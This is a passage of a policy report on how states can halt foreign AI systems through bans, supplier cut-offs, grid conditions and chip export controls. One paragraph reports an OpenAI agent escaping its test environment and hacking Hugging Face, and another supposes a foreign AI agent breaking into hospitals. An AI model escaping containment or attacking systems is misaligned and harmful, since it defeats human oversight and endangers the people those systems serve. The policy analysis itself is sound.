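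The Garante went from its first question to a ban in two days, which is very fast for a regulator. The most visible effect, the app's removal, came even sooner, and the companies said they had done it themselves. But the order was addressed only to two companies in Beijing, which had no representative in the EU and denied that it applied to them. It did not require Italian internet providers to block the website. The Garante could threaten fines and criminal penalties, but it would have struggled to impose them on companies with no staff or property in Italy.

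The order also covered only DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so an Italian company could download one and run it on a server in Italy. User data would then stay out of China, which would remove one of the Garante's main objections. If the Garante found another problem, it could give orders to the Italian company.

### The blocks on Grok

Indonesia and Malaysia acted at the network level. In January 2026, both governments objected that people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to xAI and to X, Musk's social network, on 3 and 8 January. Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, reports that the communications minister found X's answers inadequate. According to RSIS (2026), the existing safeguards relied largely on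 users reporting images after they appeared.

Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January and Malaysia followed on Sunday (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). Newswav's *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* reports that the Malaysian regulator told internet providers to block Grok's websites and mobile apps. When a reporter for the news agency AFP tried Grok in Kuala Lumpur that Sunday, it did not respond (AFP report, via LexisNexis). Malaysia issued the order eight days after its first notice, and the order seems to have worked within hours.

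One reporter's test cannot show how many people used a VPN to get around the blocks. More importantly, the blocks did not stop users in other countries. Malaysia blocked only Grok and left the rest of X open, so people there could still see images that users abroad had made with Grok. Indonesian officials were worried about fake pornography based on photos of Indonesian residents, and users abroad could still make it. The blocks could keep most people in the two countries from using Grok, but protecting people there from users elsewhere required xAI to change the tool.

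Both governments made that change a condition of restoring access. Digital Policy Alert's *Communications and Multimedia Commission lifted temporary restriction on access to Grok application* reports that Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, two days after officials met X's representatives, because X had added safeguards. After X sent written commitments, Indonesia announced on 1 February that it would restore access. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law, Komdigi Normalizes Grok* quotes an official who stressed that access was conditional and that the ministry could review it at any time.

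Two middle-income countries thus got an American company to make commitments within about three weeks, without owning any of its computers. It is unclear how much the blocks contributed. xAI had limited image generation to paying users before they began. Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's qualifying global revenue, and the EU, France and India were also looking into Grok. X may have worried more about British and EU regulators than about Indonesia.

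### When Microsoft ended a military use

A supplier can also stop a service that a government wants to keep. From 2022, Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, because it lacked the infrastructure to store them itself. The *Guardian* and the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine revealed the programme in August 2025. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands by July 2025.

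Microsoft announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of the defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith, the company's president, told employees that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report. He said the review had used only Microsoft's business records, not the customer's content, and acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the ministry had a chance to show that its use complied with the terms of service.

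The Israeli military made no official comment at the time. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* reports that, according to unnamed military officials, the unit had backed up its data before the cut-off. A senior defence source told The Jerusalem Post that operations had not suffered. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reports that intelligence sources told the *Guardian* the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

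The officials had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but their account is plausible. Copying 11,500 terabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes about eleven days, and seven weeks passed between the first article and Microsoft's announcement. Microsoft ended its part in the programme, but the surveillance may well have continued on other machines.

Berger concludes from the episode that private companies have "kill switches" too. He argues that these can be a useful check on security agencies, because courts and internal watchdogs often defer to those agencies. In this case, dependence on a foreign operator led to a restriction that Israel's own institutions had not imposed, which supports the view that dependence can sometimes help oversight. But a company could also end a lawful programme this way, and voters cannot remove its executives. Berger also expects security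 agencies to avoid foreign suppliers if such cut-offs become common, so the check might not last.

### Nayara Energy loses its email

The Indian company Nayara Energy accounts for about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. The EU sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it, as WorldECR (2025) reports. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara, and employees lost access to their official email and the company data they needed for daily work.

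Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to restore its services, complaining that Microsoft had acted solely on its "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. The court issued notice on Monday 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services at ten o'clock on Wednesday morning, before the hearing (Rediff, 2025). *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2025) reports that Microsoft confirmed the restoration and said it was discussing "service continuity" for Nayara with the EU. Nayara said the case had ended in its favour, but the court did not have to decide whether the suspension was lawful. It recorded that the immediate problem was resolved, told Microsoft to address any further concerns Nayara raised, and allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred.

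In this case Microsoft, an American company, cut off an Indian one because of European law. A government that looked only at its supplier's nationality would have expected the risk to come from American law. The outcome also suggests that a host state's courts can protect a customer even if the state owns no infrastructure, although Microsoft might have restored the services anyway.

### The prosecutor's account

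Accounts still differ on how Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, lost his email. President Trump imposed sanctions on him in February 2025. In May the Associated Press, citing ICC staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (passage reproduced in Nexa, 2025).

Smith answered that Microsoft had not ended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. In a statement, Microsoft (2025) said that it was in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", without specifying who disconnected him. A Microsoft spokesperson later told British MPs that the ICC had turned off the account, "not Microsoft", according to Ground News' *Microsoft Throws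 Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. Microsoft then apologised for an inaccuracy and asked Parliament to correct the record. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company still maintains that the court made the decisions about users' access.

Who cut off the service matters a great deal for how far customers can trust Microsoft, but less for the question of dependence, because in either version of events a US order led to an official in the Netherlands losing a service that his employer had paid for. University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025) reports that the ICC decided in October 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with Open Desk.

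Khan and Nayara lost email and office software, and only the Israeli case is known to have involved AI services. But a supplier can suspend access to a model much as it suspends a mailbox, so the tax authority could also lose access.

### A dangerous system in another country

The DeepSeek and Grok cases suggest that a state can usually stop most use of a foreign AI system at home, though some people will still get access. It has far less power over a dangerous system that runs abroad. If an AI agent on machines in Virginia started breaking into the example state's hospitals, the state could block the addresses the attack came from, but the agent might switch to others. The state's police could not enter the data centre, and the hospitals would have no subscription to cancel, so someone in the United States would have to stop the agent.

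Market pressure can reach across borders, but it works slowly. Indonesia waited weeks for commitments from X, and American audit inspectors waited two years for access to Chinese working papers after Congress passed the law that secured it. An AI agent could do its damage in an afternoon. Pressure also works only on a company that wants the market and can still control its system. Companies can lose that control, as OpenAI did when an agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

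Compute sovereignty would not solve this. If the example state replaced every foreign operator and chip on its territory, it would still have no control over the machines in Virginia. The United States has the same difficulty with a data centre in China. A government's ability to stop a dangerous system depends on where the system runs. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so most other governments would probably need American help. A country that hosts more compute can halt more systems itself, but partly because it has attracted systems that another government would otherwise have had to deal with.

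### Weights that nobody can recall

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, no one can recall them, and the copies run without contacting the developer. A request under Article 93 could make the developer stop offering the download in Europe, but it wouldn't delete existing copies there or anywhere else. This is true whether the model is American, French or Chinese.

A government can still ban the model's use and punish deployers that ignore the ban. Running a very large model takes at least a server full of accelerators, and serving many users takes more, so large-scale use would often depend on a cloud operator that some state can give orders to. However, cloud operators do not normally look at what their customers run. Small models can run on a laptop, where a ban is almost impossible to enforce.

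The same property protects the user. If the tax authority ran an open-weight model on its own servers, no foreign company could take the model away, and the regulator could stop the scoring with one order to the authority. Open weights therefore make it simpler for a state that depends on foreign suppliers to stop a model at home, but they make it impossible to stop the model worldwide. That trade-off may be good for a model that scores tax returns but very bad for one that can help build weapons.

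### The cost of doing without

A government may have all the powers it needs to stop an AI system and still be unable to afford to use them. Suppose the tax authority loses €2 million in revenue for each day without its model. If an older scoring program can take over within five days, a halt costs €10 million. If the authority has dismissed the staff who ran the old program and needs six months to buy and test a replacement, the halt costs about €360 million. Faced with that larger loss, a judge may let the model run while the developer tries to fix it, even though it still flags the wrong people.

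An authority that depends on a single supplier would face the same losses from stopping an AI system whether that supplier was foreign or domestic. Ministers might be even more reluctant to switch off a domestic data centre they had paid for.

The cases fit this reasoning, but none tests it directly, because no government halted a system that its own essential services relied on, such as the only model available to its hospitals or tax offices. Few Malaysians needed Grok to do their jobs, so blocking it caused little disruption. Unit 8200 reportedly had a backup and was considering another cloud provider, and Khan found a new email provider. Nayara could not quickly replace years of company data, and it went to court.

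Foreign ownership affects who can impose the cost. A domestic supplier can also fail or withdraw, but a foreign one may have to obey another government, and that government could force the €360 million loss on the tax authority in the middle of the filing season. British MPs raised a similar worry in February 2026. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Charlie Maynard told Microsoft's Hugh Milward that the company was "completely embedded" in the British government. Milward replied that Microsoft's infrastructure in Britain "is not on wheels" and that the United States has an interest in continuing to export its services. His second point is stronger, because the data centres will certainly stay in Britain but a supplier can suspend an account without moving them.

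A second supplier makes a halt less disruptive only if it uses a different model, since two companies that resell the same model would have to stop together. The tax authority can test its fallback by switching the model off for a week outside the filing season and having its inspectors choose which returns to examine without it.

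## Electricity supply as a source of control and of dependence

The example state owns none of the chips that run the tax authority's model, but the data centre draws its power from the state's grid. A foreign operator can bring machines, software and staff from home, but it has to get its electricity locally, whether it is American, French or Chinese.

The state can refuse a data centre a building permit or a grid connection, attach conditions to the connection, reduce the supply when power is short and, as a last resort, cut the site off. The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, or $4 billion to $5 billion for a 100-megawatt site. An operator can build elsewhere until it has spent this money. After that, it will accept many conditions to stay connected, but by then local banks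 and ministries may also depend on the data centre.

### What Ireland asks of a new data centre

Data centres used 5% of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 23% in 2025, according to Irish Examiner's *Data centres accounted for 23% of all Ireland's electricity usage last year*. Homes used 28%. In November 2021 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told the grid companies to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the electricity system's needs. The CRU said a moratorium was not appropriate, but William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* calls the result a de facto moratorium.

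The CRU published a new grid connection policy for large energy users in December 2025. Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026) explains that the policy's conditions depend on how much power a site may take from the grid, measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA). One MVA is roughly a megawatt.

| Maximum supply from the grid | What a new data centre must provide |
|---|---|
| Below 1 MVA | Nothing (exempt) |
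| 1 MVA to just under 10 MVA | On-site generation that can cover its whole maximum supply |
| 10 MVA or more | Generation or storage, on site or nearby, that at least matches its maximum supply |

Sites in the two larger groups must also match at least 80% of their annual consumption with new renewable generation in Ireland within six years of connecting. If an operator fails to meet these conditions, the grid companies can reduce the site's maximum supply or make it interruptible.

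It is too early to judge the new policy. The 2021 restrictions seem to have held back new projects more than total consumption. Irish data centres used 10% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, presumably because sites that already had contracts were filling up. The grid company EirGrid forecasts that data centres' share will reach 31% by 2034, counting only demand already under contract. A state that tightens its conditions for new connections may therefore wait years to see much effect on the data centres it already has.

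Industry and environmental groups have both complained about Ireland's data centre policies. The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026) reports the industry's complaint that slow grid connections deter investors. Three environmental groups went to court because the policy lets data centres rely on fossil fuels, according to The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026). The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026) reports the response from the regulator's lawyers that its primary role is to protect security of supply.

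### Singapore's competition for 200 megawatts

Singapore paused new data-centre projects in 2019 and awarded only 80 megawatts in a pilot round in 2022. Reported data-centre vacancy rates fell below 2%, according to Mallesons' *Singapore launches 200MW data centre call for application*.

In December 2025 Singapore's government invited companies to compete for at least 200 megawatts of data centre capacity. According to the Economic Development Board's fact sheet *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025), applicants had to show how they would strengthen Singapore as a technology hub and contribute to its economy. They also had to get at least half their power from approved green sources and keep each data centre's total energy use to no more than 1.25 times what its computers consumed.

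Singapore's government received more than 20 proposals. EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026) reports that in August 2026 it provisionally gave 50 megawatts each to four companies, two of them American (Digital Realty and Equinix). All four promised to exceed the green-energy minimum. Singapore, though a small state, thus got large foreign companies to accept demanding terms because they wanted to be there and had no other easy way to enter.

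### Conditions on AI safety

None of the conditions in Ireland or Singapore concerns AI safety. Singapore's criteria mention AI only as an industry to attract, and do not cover who will train models in the data centre or whether a regulator could test or stop those models. Other governments may have set such conditions, but Ireland and Singapore both had enough bargaining power to try to set them.

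A government could, for example, make a grid connection conditional on the operator keeping records of large training runs and suspending a customer when a court orders it. An energy regulator like the CRU would probably need new powers from parliament first. Singapore might find this easier, because its digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, already helps run the competition.

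The condition would also have to apply to the right company. Equinix and Digital Realty mostly rent space to other companies, including cloud operators, which rent machines to developers. Each of these contracts would have to pass on the obligation, so an ordinary law that applies directly to the cloud operator might be simpler. Withholding grid access would then be useful mainly as a penalty, since an operator that ignored the law could be refused its next connection.

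### When the power goes off

In March 2026 Iranian strikes hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Baxtel quotes Amazon as saying that at one site the fire department "shut off power to the facility and generators" and that the company was waiting for permission to restore it. Local officials could therefore cut both the main and backup power to an American cloud provider's data centre, although in this case the company had no reason to resist.

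The aftermath gives some idea of what a deliberate disconnection would achieve. EnterpriseAM reports that the ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery service Talabat and several payment companies were soon running again as services moved to Amazon sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. But banks, hospitals and government agencies bound by data-localization rules could not legally move their data abroad, so they had to wait (Christian, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, 2026). In May some customers' systems in Bahrain were still down and could not move to other regions, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026).

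An AI model can move faster than most of these services, because the developer can keep identical copies running in several countries. Amazon's Bedrock, which sells access to AI models, already routes requests between regions automatically, and customers can choose whether their requests stay within one area, such as the EU, or go anywhere in the world. If the state cut power to the local data centre, a customer using the worldwide option might notice an interruption of a few minutes while its software connected to another region. The model would then run in a country where the state has no authority over the machines, so cutting the power would have made oversight harder.

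How well disconnection works depends on how easily the machines' work can move elsewhere. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, rates training as hard to move because thousands of accelerators have to work in close coordination. Serving users is easier to move, and batch work that can wait, such as the tax authority's nightly scoring, is easiest. Cutting the power would therefore disrupt a training run most and the scoring least, unless a localization law kept the tax returns in the country. Even then, the state could order the tax authority to stop the scoring without shutting down every bank that used the same building.

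On-site generation further weakens the threat of a power cutoff. Ireland's policy requires medium-sized sites to be able to generate their whole supply, so to shut them down the state might have to cut off their fuel as well as their grid power. Ireland still keeps some control by treating data centres that connect only to the gas network as contrary to national policy. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

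### Why compute moves to where the power is

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, around 3% of global demand, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Grids are struggling to keep up. A grid connection can take five to ten years in many places, a new transformer takes two to three years to arrive, and a gas turbine takes about five, according to the full IEA report. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers will probably never build many of them.

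Stargate UAE, a campus planned for Abu Dhabi with OpenAI among its backers, gives an idea of the scale. Its planned capacity is 5 gigawatts. Ireland's average demand in 2025 follows from the data-centre figures above:

7,663 GWh used by data centres ÷ 0.23 ≈ 33,300 GWh in total

33,300 GWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 3.8 GW

At full power, the campus would therefore use about 1.3 times as much electricity as the whole of Ireland. Even a 1-gigawatt data centre would use about a quarter of Ireland's average demand, slightly more than all the country's existing data centres use together. A small country may be unable to host one of the largest AI data centres at a price it would accept.

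Kahn (2026) notes in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the Gulf states offer cheap energy, plenty of funding and a strategic location. The IEA counts almost 10 gigawatts of planned projects in the Middle East. It is hard to say how much of this capacity is planned there because of power shortages elsewhere, since funding and location matter too, and most of the world's gigawatt-scale projects are at a very early stage.

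When compute moves to another country, that country gains physical control over it. If the example state's hospitals used a model in Abu Dhabi, only the UAE could threaten to cut the power, and the hospitals would depend on the UAE's air defences. Two months after the strikes, Amazon told customers that repairs in the UAE would take several more months, according to heise online's *After drone attack*.

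Scarcity gave Singapore a stronger bargaining position because operators were competing to get in. In a country that operators can easily do without, the same scarcity may drive the project away, leaving the government no chance to set conditions.

### Imported fuel and grid equipment

A state that generates its own power may still need foreign fuel and equipment. The IEA reports that some technologies AI data centres need, such as power electronics and transformers, depend on materials from a few producers, notably China. Governments have restricted trade in some of the minerals and battery components involved. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, which lengthened the queue for all buyers.

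Dependence on foreign transformers and gas has less to do with AI oversight than dependence on a cloud operator does. A country that stops selling transformers can delay a new data centre, but the transformers already in place keep working. Cutting off gas would do more immediate harm, but it would also affect homes and hospitals, and the exporter could not use it to switch off a particular AI system or keep one running. An exporter could still threaten to cut off supply to put general pressure on a government, including over its AI rules.

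### What national compute costs poorer countries

*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) models the same cluster of 1,024 accelerators in four countries. The cluster would draw about 2.35 megawatts, including cooling. The table gives the paper's estimates for one year, assuming the cluster is cooled by evaporating water.

| Country | Water (million litres) | Carbon dioxide (tonnes) |
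|---|---|---|
| UAE | 34.3 | 9,624 |
| Bangladesh | 32.0 | 14,330 |
| India | 22.9 | 13,795 |
| Kenya | 13.7 | 1,964 |

Kenya does well because about 90% of its electricity is clean, much of it geothermal. The cluster would emit 412 tonnes in Sweden. A government that rents machines on a clean foreign grid may therefore cause far less pollution than one that builds at home.

These are rough estimates from national averages. The UAE cluster would need about 94,000 litres of water a day, less than the consumption of 190 residents, who each use more than 500 litres. Cooling the chips in a bath of liquid would cut the cluster's water use by about 98%. The amount is small for one cluster, but if Stargate UAE ran at its full 5 gigawatts with the same evaporative cooling, it would use as much water as about 400,000 residents, in one of the most water-stressed countries in the world.

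In Bangladesh, the reliability of the electricity supply may be a bigger problem than the amount of power. The country's draft AI policy calls for the government to buy accelerators centrally and keep several kinds of data in the country. Syed and colleagues found nothing in it about where the data centres would go or how the grid would handle the extra load, although more than a fifth of the land floods in an average year. Diesel generators can provide power during outages, but they can emit two to three times as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as even the dirtiest national grids.

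Syed and colleagues conclude that no country can maximise AI sovereignty, minimise environmental harm and keep water and power affordable for its citizens all at once. Their four cases are weak evidence for a general law, and Kenya comes fairly close to achieving all three by keeping its AI efforts small. They argue more convincingly that poorer countries should adapt small existing models, because training a leading model from scratch uses about 40,000 times as much energy as adapting a small one on eight accelerators for a week.

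The one or two servers that an auditor needs would hardly strain even a weak grid, since a server with eight H100s draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, excluding cooling.

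## Chip dependence and export controls

An auditor's server needs little electricity, but companies in at least four countries help make its eight accelerators. The table lists the main production steps and leaves out hundreds of smaller suppliers.

| Step | Leading companies | Home states |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Building the lithography machines that print its circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
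| Fabricating the processor | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Making the fast memory that feeds it data | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging processor and memory into one unit | TSMC | Taiwan |

The United States depends on this chain too, because Nvidia owns no chip factories and TSMC cannot print the finest circuits without ASML's machines. ASML buys mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and makes light sources in California. TSMC's factory in Arizona reduces American dependence somewhat, but most of the company's advanced production is in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

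A small state can therefore control a technology that no other state can supply. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government let the licence lapse that ASML needed to ship its most advanced machine to China. But the Netherlands would find it hard to use the same monopoly to supervise AI. Suppose it threatened to stop ASML's deliveries to TSMC in order to make an American developer open a model to European testers. Existing machines would go on making chips for months or years, the eventual shortage would affect phones and cars as well as AI accelerators, and the developer would be several contracts removed from TSMC. Mutual dependence gives these states a good reason not to cut each other off, but it is poorly suited to auditing AI developers.

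### How American law follows a chip abroad

Suppose the data centre in the example state needs 2,000 more Nvidia accelerators. Even if they travel from Taiwan without passing through the United States, the seller may still need a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, decides whether a licence is required under the Export Administration Regulations, based on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

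The regulations cover goods in or from the United States. They also cover foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, which is 25% by value for most destinations. The foreign direct product rule adds goods that a foreign factory makes with certain American technology, software or equipment, even if the goods contain no American parts. Chip designers around the world use American design software, and TSMC's factories use many American machines, so the rule covers practically every advanced accelerator that TSMC makes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this rule still applies to advanced computing goods worldwide.

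Sharing knowledge can also count as an export. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip-design technology to a Chinese colleague in the same room, American law treats this as an export to China. These "deemed exports" involve technology and source code, so they seldom concern a foreign regulator, who wants to test a model and doesn't need to know how the chip is made.

American officials cannot enter a data centre in the example state without its consent. They can fine a company that has assets in the United States and put a foreign company on a list that bars it from receiving American technology. The main penalty for a company with no American assets is losing its next shipment of that technology.

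### From country caps to rules about customers

The United States began restricting AI chip exports in October 2022, with China as the main target. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, would have extended licence requirements to the whole world. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips almost freely, while countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, could have bought almost none. Every other country, including Poland, Switzerland and India, would have faced a cap of roughly 50,000 H100s up to 2027. Operators that met American security standards could have exceeded the caps, but an approved global operator could have placed no more than 7% of its AI compute in any one capped country.

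After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It then made decisions one country at a time, and decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. In January 2026, BIS changed how it reviews licences for certain advanced chips (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). One aim was to keep Chinese companies using American designs. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that the sales help Chinese developers in the short term but do not seem to have slowed China's effort to replace American chips. A supplier state apparently cannot rely on sales alone to keep a large customer dependent.

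The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and closes a gap in the older controls that let Chinese developers who could not buy accelerators rent them in a third country. The gap existed because BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

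Under the new rule, anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks.

Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100:

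989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Under the same assumptions as the earlier 29-day example, 760 such chips would take a little over a year to perform the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The American threshold is therefore low enough to affect many customers who are far from training a leading model. It also applies to the total number of chips across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's chips among several buildings.

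The rule applies to chips that buyers already own. If a data centre starts serving such customers on a large scale after its accelerators have arrived, its owner or operator must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call the rule's legal claims about these older deployments contestable, but an operator that hopes to buy the next generation of chips will hesitate to challenge them in court.

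BIS also now requires a licence for advanced chips sent to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it considers the risk of smuggling there unacceptable. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files reports. A Malaysian company that wants to build an AI data centre in Johor must therefore wait for a decision from BIS, while Amazon could build one there without a licence. The quickest way for these five governments to get more compute at home is to let an American company run it, so their dependence on foreign chips makes it harder to stop depending on foreign operators.

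### What the UAE accepted in return for chips

On 19 November 2025, the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each to the Emirati AI company G42 and the Saudi AI company Humain. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would monitor compliance. The statement did not specify the requirements, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called for them to be published.

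In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into a more favourable group of countries. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that BIS justified the change partly by the country's commitments to protect American technology. Only approved buyers can get advanced chips without a licence:

| Buyer in the UAE | Licence-free AI chips? |
|---|---|
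| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes |
| State-owned companies and government contractors | Not on the strength of their government ties |
| Amazon, Apple, xAI and some other American companies | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes, until April 2027 |

The first two rows and the last row come from Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). The information on the American companies comes from Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026).

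The rule, as quoted by Skadden, ends G42 and Core42's eligibility if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 10, 2027". (Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* gives the expiry date as 6 April.) If the UAE's leading AI company became American, it would be as exposed to US orders and CLOUD Act warrants as Amazon is. The UAE would still have the building, the staff and the power switch, but no longer a domestic operator.

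Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, think it is unclear what the United States got in return for easing the rules. It is just as unclear what the UAE gave up. Nothing in the published terms stops an Emirati regulator from testing a model in a G42 data centre or ordering G42 to switch it off. The regulator might even benefit, because it could ask to see the records G42 must now keep for BIS. But unpublished security terms could limit who may enter the building or read the logs, and outsiders cannot check whether they do.

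The Gulf approvals and the November rule give the United States some of the influence over foreign operators that it already has over American ones. Before signing such a deal, a mid-sized state could at least ask that its own regulator receive every report the operator sends to Washington.

### Measuring distance by delay

BIS cannot enforce these controls if it does not know where the chips are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. They often buy through shell companies in countries that the controls do not cover, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export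 Control* (2025). These devices can track a shipment to a warehouse, but they are not much help in locating the chips two years later.

The alternative is to have the chip itself answer. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Abu Dhabi gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away:

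300,000 km/s × 0.004 s ÷ 2 = 600 km

If a chip's reply shows that it is within 2,000 kilometres of Abu Dhabi, the chip cannot be in China, but it could be in Iran, across the Gulf. Ruling out Iran would take a reply within about one millisecond. A slow reply proves little, because a busy network can delay a reply even from a chip in the next building.

A smuggler can make a chip look farther away than it is, but cannot make it look nearer as long as the replies come from that chip. Each chip therefore signs its replies with a secret key stored in its hardware. If the smuggler copied the key, an ordinary computer in Abu Dhabi could send replies in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

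The method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judges a version that needs only new software to be feasible and fairly cheap. The method's main limitation is that it gives only a location. A separate IAPS study, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, treats checking a chip's location, its user and its use as three different tasks. A Chinese tenant could be using a chip that is correctly located in Johor, which the November rule tries to prevent. BIS would still need the operator's records to identify the tenant.

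### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), it would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad.

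The mechanism need not be on the chip. The department could choose inspections, written statements from companies or timed signals. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, rightly objects that the text asks only for "periodic" inspections, which would let an owner who knows the date move chips in or out before the inspectors arrive. Inspections, unlike signals, would also require American officials to get the host state's consent.

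The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions that the company could of course meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In mid-November 2026 lawmakers were still negotiating over whether to add the bill to the annual defence bill, whose final text they expected to release in December.

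### Who would hold the keys

China objected to tracking features in American chips before any law required them. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' statements that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches and argued that adding them would help hackers.

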